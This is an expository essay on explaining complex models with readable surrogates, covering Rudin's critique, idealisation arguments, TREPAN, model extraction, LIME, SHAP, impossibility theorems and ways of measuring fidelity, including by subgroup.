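Even a very long model might be readable in parts. The telephone directory of a large city has a long description because no rule generates the numbers, but anyone can find a number in it within a minute, since alphabetical order lets the reader skip almost everything and each entry makes sense without the others. The parity of ten bits is the opposite case, because its description fits on one line but each bit is uninformative without the other nine.

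Cammarata and Nanda disagree about how closely large networks resemble the directory. If networks do resemble it, that will help with some purposes more than others. A doctor who wanted to know how a network treats asthma could look up the relevant part, but someone who wanted to rule out a secret trigger would have to check every entry and would still face Nanda's objection about combinations.

### Rudin's dilemma

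Rudin uses the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity to argue against explaining black boxes at all. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any less faithful explanation is open to her objection to the surrogate with 90% agreement, that the user cannot tell when it is wrong.

The parity example helps clarify the first half. A neural network trained to compute parity might have hundreds of weights, while the sentence about odd numbers matches all its outputs. A perfect explanation can therefore be much shorter than the model as its developers wrote it down, and may describe quite different steps from the ones the model takes. But Rudin's practical point still holds, because anyone who had the sentence would no longer need the network.

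*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews, reports the same tension among users. Explanations shown to be faithful to a model's internal mechanisms can strike users as opaque or arbitrary, while explanations they find useful may be only loosely connected to what the model did. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises the case against post-hoc explanations before replying to it. Critics call them "fool's gold" that offers "ersatz" understanding, and point to a study in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results for untrained models.

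Rudin gives an example of a misleading surrogate from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both factors are correlated with race in all the datasets she has worked with, so a surrogate based on race could match the predictions fairly well. Used as an explanation, it would falsely imply that the model had flagged a defendant because he was black. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this does not follow. Because the formula is secret, she claims only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with the other factors. She suggests calling such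 surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

### The idealisation defence

Several philosophers reply that Rudin's standard would also rule out much of science. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas, with $R$ a constant. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Both assumptions are false of every real gas, but chemists use the law all the time and learn a great deal from it.

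Will Fleisher defends surrogates along these lines in *Understanding idealization and explainable AI* (2022). An idealisation is a feature of a scientific model that misrepresents what is being modelled, and most philosophers who work on understanding accept that idealised models can provide a lot of understanding. Fleisher argues that methods such as LIME work in much the same way, except that they are models of a model. He is responding to the objection that these methods merely rationalise, which he considers the most pressing objection in principle. Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) replies directly to Rudin that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. Sullivan judges a distortion by whether it belongs to a successful idealisation or deceives the user.

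Oh adds that readable models are simplifications too. A logistic regression for pneumonia leaves out most of what happens in a patient's lungs. Oh argues that if we accept such a model because it is understandable and has some fidelity to the world, we can accept a surrogate that is understandable and has some fidelity to the complex model. The comparison is partly fair, but a doctor who uses a surrogate to learn about patients relies on two approximations, the surrogate's of the complex model and the complex model's of the world, and either can introduce errors.

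Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Klein and colleagues trained models to detect the disease in microscope images and used explanation methods to find what the models relied on. The results led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin, and to test its association with diabetes using statistical models that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index. The islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells. The explanations did not have to be perfectly faithful, because the researchers used them only to decide what to measure.

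### When the comparison with science holds

Chemists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know what it leaves out and where that matters. At 300 kelvin, a mole of carbon dioxide in 24.6 litres has a pressure of about one atmosphere, and the law is right to within about half a percent. At the same temperature in half a litre, the law gives 49 atmospheres, but the real pressure is closer to 39. Chemists can predict this error because the volume of the molecules and the attraction between them matter more when the gas is dense, and the van der Waals equation corrects for both.

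The user of a surrogate often knows only its overall fidelity. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with a hospital's model on 100 of 1,000 patients, all of them among the 120 who are pregnant. A doctor who knows this can ignore the surrogate for pregnant patients and rely on it as a guide to the model's outputs for the other 880. If the 100 disagreements are scattered without any visible pattern, fidelity is still 90%, but for every patient she faces a one-in-ten risk that the surrogate disagrees with the model. Rudin's objection applies to the scattered case and is much weaker in the other. To find out which case applies, someone has to test where the surrogate fails as well as how often.

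Sullivan describes idealisations as intentional distortions, which is only partly true of surrogates. A developer who limits a decision tree to four questions chooses to leave out any rule that needs more. But the fitting program determines which rules are dropped, usually by keeping those that most increase average agreement with the original model. Patterns that affect few patients are likely to be dropped first, so someone using a surrogate to look for rare dangerous behaviour will probably miss it.

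Unlike the chemist, the doctor can run both the complex model and the surrogate on her patient and compare their outputs, so she does not have to guess whether this patient is one of the 10%. Even if the outputs match, the complex model may not have used the factors that the surrogate shows her. The defendant in Rudin's example would need to know whether it did.

Even a perfect explanation of a model may not show scientists the real causes of what it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish reliability, which is how well the model's predictions match what happened, from faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither check examines how the phenomenon works, so a model could pass both and still make correct predictions without using the real causes. For example, a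 perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would still have included the asthma rule without the reason for it. Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can supply hypotheses when other evidence supports them, but cannot establish mechanisms. That fits the diabetes study, where the evidence for the link with fat cells came from the later measurements.

The defenders accept that an idealisation must be justified. Oh asks users to stay aware of where an explanation departs from the truth, but admits having no measurable criteria for how much departure is acceptable. Sullivan examines two popular kinds of explanation: feature-importance scores, which rate how much each input contributed to an output, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. She finds that the leading methods of both kinds are subject to what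 she calls idealisation failure, and suggests remedies. Her reply to Rudin thus refutes the argument that a surrogate is worthless because it is partly false, but developers must still show, for each surrogate and each use, that the falsehoods are harmless.

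## Fitting a readable surrogate to a complex model

Whether a surrogate's falsehoods do any harm depends on where they fall, and that depends largely on how the developer fitted it. The recipe for a global surrogate has changed little since the 1990s:

1. Collect or generate a large set of inputs.
2. Run the complex model on each input and record its output as the label.
3. Fit a small decision tree, or an ordered list of "if ... then" rules, to those labels.
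4. Prune it by cutting branches or rules that add length but little agreement.
5. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

A hospital that wants another thousand true outcomes has to wait for another thousand patients, but a developer who wants another thousand labels only has to run the model again. Labels are therefore cheap, and much of the difficulty lies in choosing the inputs. (Engineers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast stand-in for a slow simulation, which, as Palar, Saves and colleagues point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), is often a black box itself.)

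### TREPAN

A classic algorithm of this kind is TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It grows a decision tree from the top down to approximate a trained neural network. Before choosing how to split a node, it examines at least 1,000 inputs that would reach that node. If the training data contains too few, TREPAN generates more by drawing a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions that lead to the node. It then uses the network to label these inputs. This avoids the shortage of data that ordinary tree-learning programs face near the bottom of the tree.

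To decide which node to expand next, TREPAN gives each node $n$ the score

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A node that 5% of inputs reach, with only 60% fidelity, scores 0.02 and has to wait. If the tree hits its size limit first, the rarer group keeps its poor fidelity.

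TREPAN's questions can count. One node can ask whether at least three of five findings are present, so the CURB65 threshold of three points would fit into a single question. The algorithm stops splitting a node once it is 95% confident that the network gives at least 95% of the inputs there the same label, and Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 questions. They tested the trees on four tasks, alongside ordinary trees that a standard program, C4.5, had learned directly from the true outcomes:

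| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on every task, although the difference for DNA promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, the ordinary tree averaged 155 questions and the TREPAN tree 10. But the extracted trees disagreed with the networks on between one in 24 and one in seven inputs, even though each network had only one middle layer of at most 40 units.

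### The price of a leaf

Pruning needs a rule for when extra agreement is worth extra length. With the number of leaves as the measure of size, the general objective that Vidal and Ferry give for surrogates becomes

$$\min_{g} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x) \neq f(x)\,] + \lambda \cdot \text{leaves}(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model, the first term is one minus the fidelity of the tree $g$, and $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf. Suppose one tree has 8 leaves and 92% fidelity, and another has 20 leaves and 96%. At a price of 0.005 per leaf, the small tree costs 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 and the large one 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, so the small tree wins. At a price of 0.002 the costs are 0.096 and 0.08, and the large tree wins. The complex model cannot settle the right price, which depends on how long a tree the intended reader can follow.

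### Model extraction

Two decades after TREPAN, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) improved the sampling. If one input in 1,000 satisfies all the conditions on the path to a deep node, a program that generates inputs at random and discards the unsuitable ones needs about 1,000 attempts for each one it can use. Bastani and colleagues instead describe the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, cut each cluster down to the region that the path allows, and sample from what remains, so every input is usable. The complex model labels these inputs, and the program picks the question that most reduces the Gini impurity, which is the chance that two random inputs at the same node have different labels.

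They also prove that, with enough samples, the extracted tree will almost certainly agree, on all but a tiny share of inputs, with the tree of the same size that the procedure would build from unlimited data. The proof assumes that the density of the sampled inputs is continuous, bounded and confined to a limited region, and that no two candidate questions tie for best. It does not show that the tree built from unlimited data would resemble the complex model. Agreement is also measured only over the generated inputs, which may differ from the real ones.

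The method beat CART, a standard tree-learning program, on all 12 problems in one comparison. The researchers measured fidelity with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. For a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) trained on prostate cancer data, their tree scored 0.900 and CART's scored 0.818. On breast cancer data the gap was smaller, at 0.957 against 0.945. Their main test case was a forest that predicts diabetes. Its own F1 score against the true outcomes was only 0.24, so even a surrogate that matched it perfectly would have predicted diabetes poorly.

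A related workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), shows that such a tree can reveal a forest's use of an invalid feature but can also omit a feature the forest uses. The researchers trained a forest to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included an invalid feature, the time until it returned. That feature appeared in all ten extracted trees and at the top of six. In another test, they trained ten forests to predict students' grades, with gender among the features, and gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees. In those seven cases, switching a student's recorded gender changed the forest's prediction by an average of 0.49 points out of 20. The average change was still 0.25 points in the three cases where the tree omitted gender, so its absence from the tree did not mean that the forest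 ignored it.

### Optimal trees and exact copies

TREPAN and model extraction are greedy, because they choose the best test for one node at a time and never reconsider it. This approach can fail badly, for example on a model that outputs "yes" when two numbers between -1 and 1 have the same sign. A tree with four leaves can copy this model exactly by testing whether the first number is positive and then whether the second is. But neither test by itself reduces the disagreement between the tree and the model, so a greedy program stops with a single leaf, even with unlimited data.

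Newer programs search over whole trees. Vidal and Ferry point out that a developer can fit a surrogate with any program that finds optimal trees or rule lists, using the complex model's outputs in place of true outcomes. They cite accuracy gains of a few percentage points over greedy trees on ordinary prediction tasks. The search takes a lot of computation, and a 2025 method called SPLIT saves time by optimising the upper levels of the tree exactly and finishing the lower ones greedily.

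Other recent methods establish fidelity by using a solver to search for any input on which the two models differ, rather than estimating agreement from a sample. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that uses this search to shrink a large collection of trees. The program proposes a smaller collection, searches for a counterexample, adds any it finds as a constraint and tries again, until it can prove that none exists. Two methods from 2026 relax the requirement so that the collection can shrink further. One requires exact agreement only in the region where realistic inputs lie, and the other requires it only for inputs in that region on which the original model is confident.

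An earlier algorithm of the same family, "born-again trees" (2020), converts a forest into the smallest single tree that computes exactly the same function. This answers Rudin's objection that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, but the smallest exact tree may still be too large to read. Even deciding whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard. Nobody has extended such proofs of equivalence to networks with billions of parameters, for which developers still rely on fidelity measured on samples.

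### LIME

If a small tree's predictions differ too often from a large network's, the alternative is a local surrogate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method for fitting one.

LIME first restates the input as a row of switches that a person can understand. For an email, there is one switch per word, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For a photograph, each switch controls a patch of similar pixels, and turning it off greys out the patch. LIME makes several thousand copies of the input with random switches turned off, runs the complex model on all of them, and fits a short weighted sum to the outputs, so that copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, the explanation of the input $x$ is

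$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

- $z$ is an altered copy of the input, and $z'$ is its row of switches.
- $f(z)$ is the complex model's output for that copy, and $g(z')$ is the surrogate's.
- $G$ is the set of weighted sums that LIME may choose from.
- $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of the copy, which shrinks as its distance $D(x,z)$ from the original grows.
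- $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight shrinks.
- $\Omega(g)$ is the penalty for complexity. In Ribeiro and colleagues' version it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ switches and infinite otherwise.

LIME can expose faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier's prediction for one message relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would have been less accurate on messages from other sources, which its held-out accuracy could not reveal.

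They also note that switches that remove patches cannot explain a model that calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, since the tint is in every patch. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, no weighted sum will approximate it well. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

### A worked example

Consider a model that multiplies two numbers, each between -1 and 1:

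$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$$

The best global linear surrogate is zero everywhere. Each input $(x_1, x_2)$ has a mirror image $(-x_1, x_2)$ with the opposite output, so any slope that improves the fit on one side of the square worsens it equally on the other. The surrogate's average squared error is 1/9, as large as the variation it was supposed to explain. As with the parity of ten bits, the zero weights do not show that both numbers matter.

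At the point (0.5, -0.8) the model outputs -0.4, and the linear function that matches its value and slopes there is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = -0.8\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.4$$

To keep the arithmetic short, this surrogate uses the two numbers directly instead of switches. It matches the model closely nearby. At (0.6, -0.7), for example, the model gives -0.42 and the surrogate gives -0.43. At the far corner (-1, 1), however, the model gives -1 and the surrogate gives 1.7. The model's output minus the surrogate's is $(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 + 0.8)$. The average square of this difference over the whole region is about 0.57, about five times the error of the global surrogate, which gives the same output everywhere.

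The weights correctly describe the effect of small changes at this point, but not the model's behavior in general, because at (0.5, 0.8) the weight on $x_1$ becomes +0.8. A user who reads "$x_1$ counts against you" needs to know for which inputs that holds, and the surrogate does not include that information.

Even near the point, the answer depends on the kernel width. If LIME samples evenly from the whole square and applies the weights above, a very large sample gives these results:

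| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Surrogate's output at (0.5, -0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | -0.78 | 0.50 | -0.40 |
| 0.5 | -0.63 | 0.44 | -0.39 |
| 1 | -0.37 | 0.24 | -0.29 |
| 5 | -0.02 | 0.01 | -0.02 |

A narrow kernel recovers the local slopes, while a wide one gives the useless global fit again. The better row is easy to identify here because the model's formula is only one line long. For a network, the user would have to choose the width without knowing how quickly the model's behaviour changes.

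### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), replaces the choice of kernel width with a set of principles. It uses the economist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output.

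The rule needs a value $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the features, namely the output one would expect on learning only the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $M$ features. The bracket is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ joins the subset. The fraction makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could arrive.

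In the product example, both numbers average zero. Learning either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves the expected output at zero, and learning both changes it to -0.4. The whole -0.4 is therefore credited to whichever number is learned second. Averaging over the two orders gives each number a credit of -0.2.

Lundberg and Lee call SHAP an additive method because its surrogate has the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

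where each $z'_i$ is 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it is missing. They require three things of it. The contributions must add up to the model's actual output, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much in every combination as before, its contribution must not fall. For a given $v$, only the Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME produces a surrogate of the same form, but Lundberg and Lee show that its usual weights break at least one of these requirements.

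The theorem is a strong argument for SHAP over other ways of dividing a prediction among features, but it does not show that dividing a prediction this way is a good way to describe a model. An additive surrogate has one number per feature and no term for interactions, so it must divide each interaction among the features involved. A reader cannot tell from the two values of -0.2 that either feature would have had no effect if the other had been zero.

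The theorem also leaves open what it means for a feature to be missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of $v$ matters. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data the two are always equal and average zero. For an input where both equal 1, Lundberg and Lee's definition takes the expected output given the known features. Learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so each feature gets 0.5 of the credit. The common shortcut treats the features as independent and gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The first answer could lead a refused loan applicant to dispute a fact the model ignored. The second avoids this but requires running the model on inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, which never occur in the data.

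Exact calculation is also infeasible for most models, since 20 features have over a million subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting a weighted sum to a sample of subsets, much as LIME does. Vidal and Ferry note that a faster method for decision trees is exact, but only for one choice of $v$.

### What many dimensions do to the samples

All these methods probe the complex model with inputs generated by a program. This is harmless with two features, because a few thousand points cover the input space, but three problems arise as the number of features grows.

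Some of the made-up inputs are unlike any real data. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients are children, 10% have smoked for over 20 years, and no patient is both. A program that draws each feature separately, as TREPAN does, will give a child a long-term smoker's history in 1% of the records it generates. With 100 separate pairs of features like this one, about 63% of the records would contain at least one impossible combination. Bastani and colleagues' clusters preserve some of the links between features, but within each cluster the features are still independent. The complex model never trained on such records, so its outputs for them may have little to do with how it treats real patients. A surrogate that fits those outputs well can still mislead when the inputs change (distribution shift).

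In high dimensions, most pairs of random points are about the same distance apart. Two random points in a square with sides of length 1 are 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are far closer than others. In a cube with 1,000 dimensions, the average distance is 12.9 and the standard deviation is still about 0.24, less than 2% of the average. Nearly every sample is then about equally far from the input that LIME is explaining. A wide kernel gives all of them almost the same weight, so the surrogate is no longer local. A kernel of width 1 gives a sample slightly closer than usual hundreds of times the weight of a typical one, so the fit depends on only a handful of samples.

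The explanation then changes with the random seed, the number that determines which samples the program draws. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its weights. *GLIME* (2023) gives reason for doubt when the kernel is narrow. It proves that LIME's estimate settles down once the number of samples is of the order of

$$\frac{d^5 \, 2^{4d} \, e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\epsilon^{2}} \, \log\frac{4d}{\delta}$$

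where $d$ is the number of switches, $\epsilon$ is the error the user will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For 20 switches, the factor $2^{4d}$ alone is about $10^{24}$. This many samples are enough, but the proof does not show that they are necessary, and LIME may settle much sooner. The proof also assumes that a coin toss sets each switch. With 50 words, a coin toss for each would leave 45 or more in place about twice in a billion attempts. Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure first picks at random how many words to keep, which produces many more copies close to the original.

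Global surrogates also vary between runs. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared them node by node. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of the questions matched between an average pair of trees, and with 20,000 samples 67% did. An older method managed only 22% and 25%. Even with the newer method and the larger sample, a third of the questions still depended on random sampling. Two trees can contain different questions and give similar outputs, so this need not mean low fidelity, but a reader should not treat any particular question as a fact about the forest.

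### What LIME computes for a simple model

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) tests LIME in a case where the right answer is known in advance. It assumes that the complex model is itself a weighted sum, that the data follow a bell curve with the same spread in every feature, and that LIME applies no penalty for complexity. Under these assumptions, it derives an exact formula for the weights that LIME gives on average.

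The result is that each LIME weight is proportional to the model's true slope for that feature, so a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero. But the factor of proportionality depends on the kernel width, and at some widths it is also zero, which removes even important features from the explanation.

The cause is how LIME handles numeric features such as age. It divides the training data for each feature into quarters, and the switch records whether a sample falls in the same quarter as the original. The LIME weight is the weighted average output for samples inside that quarter minus the weighted average for those outside it. Take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an input at 0.6, whose quarter runs from 0 to about 0.67. Samples on one side of this quarter have lower outputs, and samples on the other side have higher ones. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formula,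 at a kernel width of about 0.88 (where the kernel divides the squared distance by twice the squared width), the average outside equals the average inside, so the weight is zero however steep the model's slope. With a narrower kernel, samples just above 0.67 dominate the outside average, and the weight has the opposite sign to the slope.

They also show that LIME's local error generally stays above zero, even for a model this simple. LIME's surrogate uses features that are either on or off, so it cannot follow a slope. In this case, LIME replaced a model that was already readable with a less accurate one.

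A follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), covers LIME's default settings and more kinds of model. It confirms that LIME behaves well for weighted sums, but finds that it can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into blocks, such as the decision trees that make up random forests. Results for text and images are more favourable. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds LIME's explanations meaningful for weighted sums and simple trees, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds the same for weighted sums and elementary shape detectors. None of these proofs covers a large neural network in full. Developers have also produced many variants of LIME, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites versions for graphs, survival data and time series.

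### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether the scores that an attribution method gives to features are enough for a user to tell how the model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital may want to know whether its model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

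Their main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs, such as the training data. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another widely used method.

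A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose $x$ varies evenly between -1 and 1, and the model is either $x^2$ or $\tfrac{2}{3} - x^2$. Both models output 1/3 on average and also at $x \approx 0.577$, so completeness makes the score at that point zero for both. Yet a small increase in $x$ raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. A user who sees a score of zero cannot tell which model she has, and she would be wrong to conclude that $x$ makes no difference in either.

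The general theorem assumes that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way inside the neighbourhood and another way outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. For any two behaviours near the input, one can then adjust the models outside the neighbourhood until their scores match. If one model's output rises near the input and the other's falls, and the user's test returns "the output rises" with probability $p$ given those scores, it does so for both models. The test is therefore right about the rising model with probability $p$ and about the falling one with probability $1 - p$, which is no better than random guessing.

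This result concerns the worst case, so a method could fail on contrived models but work on ordinary ones. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a calculation for random polynomials and experiments on eight standard datasets, where these methods also failed to identify the model's behaviour reliably. They cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is invalid in general. The theorem does not apply when the user knows that the model is a weighted sum, and for tiny changes to the input the model's slope gives the right answer.

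A defender of SHAP can reply that it was meant to divide a prediction fairly among the input features, not to predict the effect of changing them. Lundberg and Lee supported it with user studies that compared its values with human intuition. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it is little help to a loan applicant who wants to know what to change.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that it is unsurprising when a linear explanation fails on a highly non-linear model. It also proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features together. In the product example, a single score of -0.4 for the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ would stop the reader from treating them as separate causes, but it would not show what happens if $x_1$ rises.

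Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. At (0.5, -0.8) the product model outputs -0.40. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 gives -0.48, and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 gives -0.35, so two more runs answer both questions without a surrogate. A surrogate is therefore often unnecessary for a specific question about one input. Direct queries work less well for a user who does not yet know what to ask. With 1,000 features, checking every pair for an interaction at a single input takes about half a million runs, and a surrogate that is wrong in places may still help the user decide which pairs to check first.

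## What agreement between surrogate and model does and does not show

Anyone who uses a surrogate to decide what to ask a complex model needs to know how far to believe it. Developers usually offer a single fidelity figure as the answer, but researchers also use more demanding tests. Arranged roughly from weak to strict, they are:

| Test | What a pass gives a reader reason to believe |
|---|---|
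| Average agreement | The surrogate will usually match the model on new inputs from the same source |
| Agreement by subgroup | The same is true within each group tested |
| Agreement under distribution shift | The match will probably survive the kinds of change tested |
| Same response to changed inputs | Altering a feature affects the model roughly as the surrogate indicates |
| Same internal steps | The model reaches its outputs the way the surrogate does |

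None of these tests compares the surrogate's or the model's predictions with the true outcomes, so a surrogate could pass all five and perfectly describe a model that predicts outcomes poorly.

### Average agreement

Suppose a lender tests a surrogate on 10,000 randomly chosen applicants, and it gives the same answer as the complex model for 9,500 of them. Its fidelity is 95%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. A reader can expect a similar rate of agreement for other applicants from the same population, but learns very little about disagreements too rare to appear in the sample.

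When outputs are numbers, researchers often report the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2(f,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

Here $f$ is the complex model and $g$ the surrogate. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), a study of a language network that grades student essays, requires a good score on this measure before a surrogate is interpreted. Its surrogates scored 0.81 to 0.95 on essays not used to fit them, which leaves 5% to 19% of the variation unexplained. Small weighted sums of the same features fitted less well, so the study used random forests, which are themselves hard to interpret.

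In *Faithful to What?*, Jackson Eshbaugh examined whether a surrogate that matches a network also captures what makes the network accurate. He trained three predictors on each dataset: a neural network, a linear baseline fitted to the true outcomes, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. His "linearity score" is the $R^2$ between the network and the best linear surrogate, so a score near 1 means a weighted sum can reproduce the network's outputs almost perfectly. The other columns below give each predictor's $R^2$ against the true outcomes.

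| Dataset | Linearity score | Network | Linear baseline | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | -0.01 | 0.98 | about -0.01 | about -0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The synthetic data follow $y = x \sin x$ plus noise, for $x$ between -4 and 4. This curve is symmetric about zero, so no straight line fits it, and the linearity score correctly indicates that the network's function is not linear. On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but it predicted costs less well than the baseline, an equally simple model fitted without using the network. The 8% that the surrogate missed included what made the network better than a linear model.

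Chance in the test sample or differences in fitting probably explain some of the insurance gap, and the paper gives no margin of error for these figures. The best linear copy of a network differs from the best linear model of the data only if a weighted sum of the inputs can predict part of the network's errors. If all the insurance figures came from least-squares fits on one large sample, that predictable part would account for 0.11 of the 0.13 of variation that the network missed. A simple linear correction would then raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausibly high.

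Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give a more favourable account of simple summaries. They prove that when features are independent, adding up the average effect of each feature gives the best possible additive summary of a model. The summary misses exactly the part that comes from interactions, and they argue that fitting an additive model in the first place would lose the same information. For the model that multiplies two numbers, the summary misses everything. The proof does not carry over to dependent features. On 13 real datasets, 48% of the scores for other explanation methods exceeded the ceiling it sets for independent features.

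Selbæk and Hammer also show how an agreement score can be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. SHAP's contributions add up to the model's output minus its average, so predicting a new input by averaging the totals of nearby explained inputs only averages the model's own outputs. Invented contributions with the same totals would score just as well. They propose deliberately damaging the explanation, for example by shuffling which feature values go with which effects, and checking that the score drops sharply. Two of the six measures of explanation quality they tested failed. One did not reliably distinguish shuffled explanations from intact ones, and the other scored the damaged version higher.

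A surrogate with no skill at a task can still agree closely with the model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) finds that the predictions of small language models can correlate strongly with those of much larger ones on tasks where the small models do no better than guessing. This is possible because two sets of scores can rise and fall together while one stays on the wrong side of the cut-off for a correct answer.

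### Agreement by subgroup

The lender's surrogate disagrees with the model on 500 of the 10,000 applicants. Suppose 400 of these disagreements fall in a minority group of 1,000. Fidelity is then 60% for that group and 98.9% for the other 9,000:

$$\frac{1000-400}{1000} = 60\% \qquad \frac{9000-100}{9000} \approx 98.9\%$$

For a yes-or-no decision, 60% agreement is not much better than a coin toss. A member of the minority who used the surrogate to understand her refusal would be badly served, even though its published fidelity was 95%.

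The surrogate could also hide how the model treats her group. Suppose the model approves 200 of the 1,000 minority applicants (20%) and 5,400 of the others (60%). If the surrogate also approves the 400 minority applicants on whom it disagrees with the model, and its 100 errors elsewhere cancel out, it approves 60% of both groups. An auditor who looked only at the surrogate would see equal approval rates, although the model approves minority applicants a third as often as the others.

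*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a surrogate's approval gap differs from the model's by the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups, where errors in opposite directions cancel. Here the surrogate's average error is 40 percentage points for the minority and zero for everyone else, so its gap is off by 40 points.

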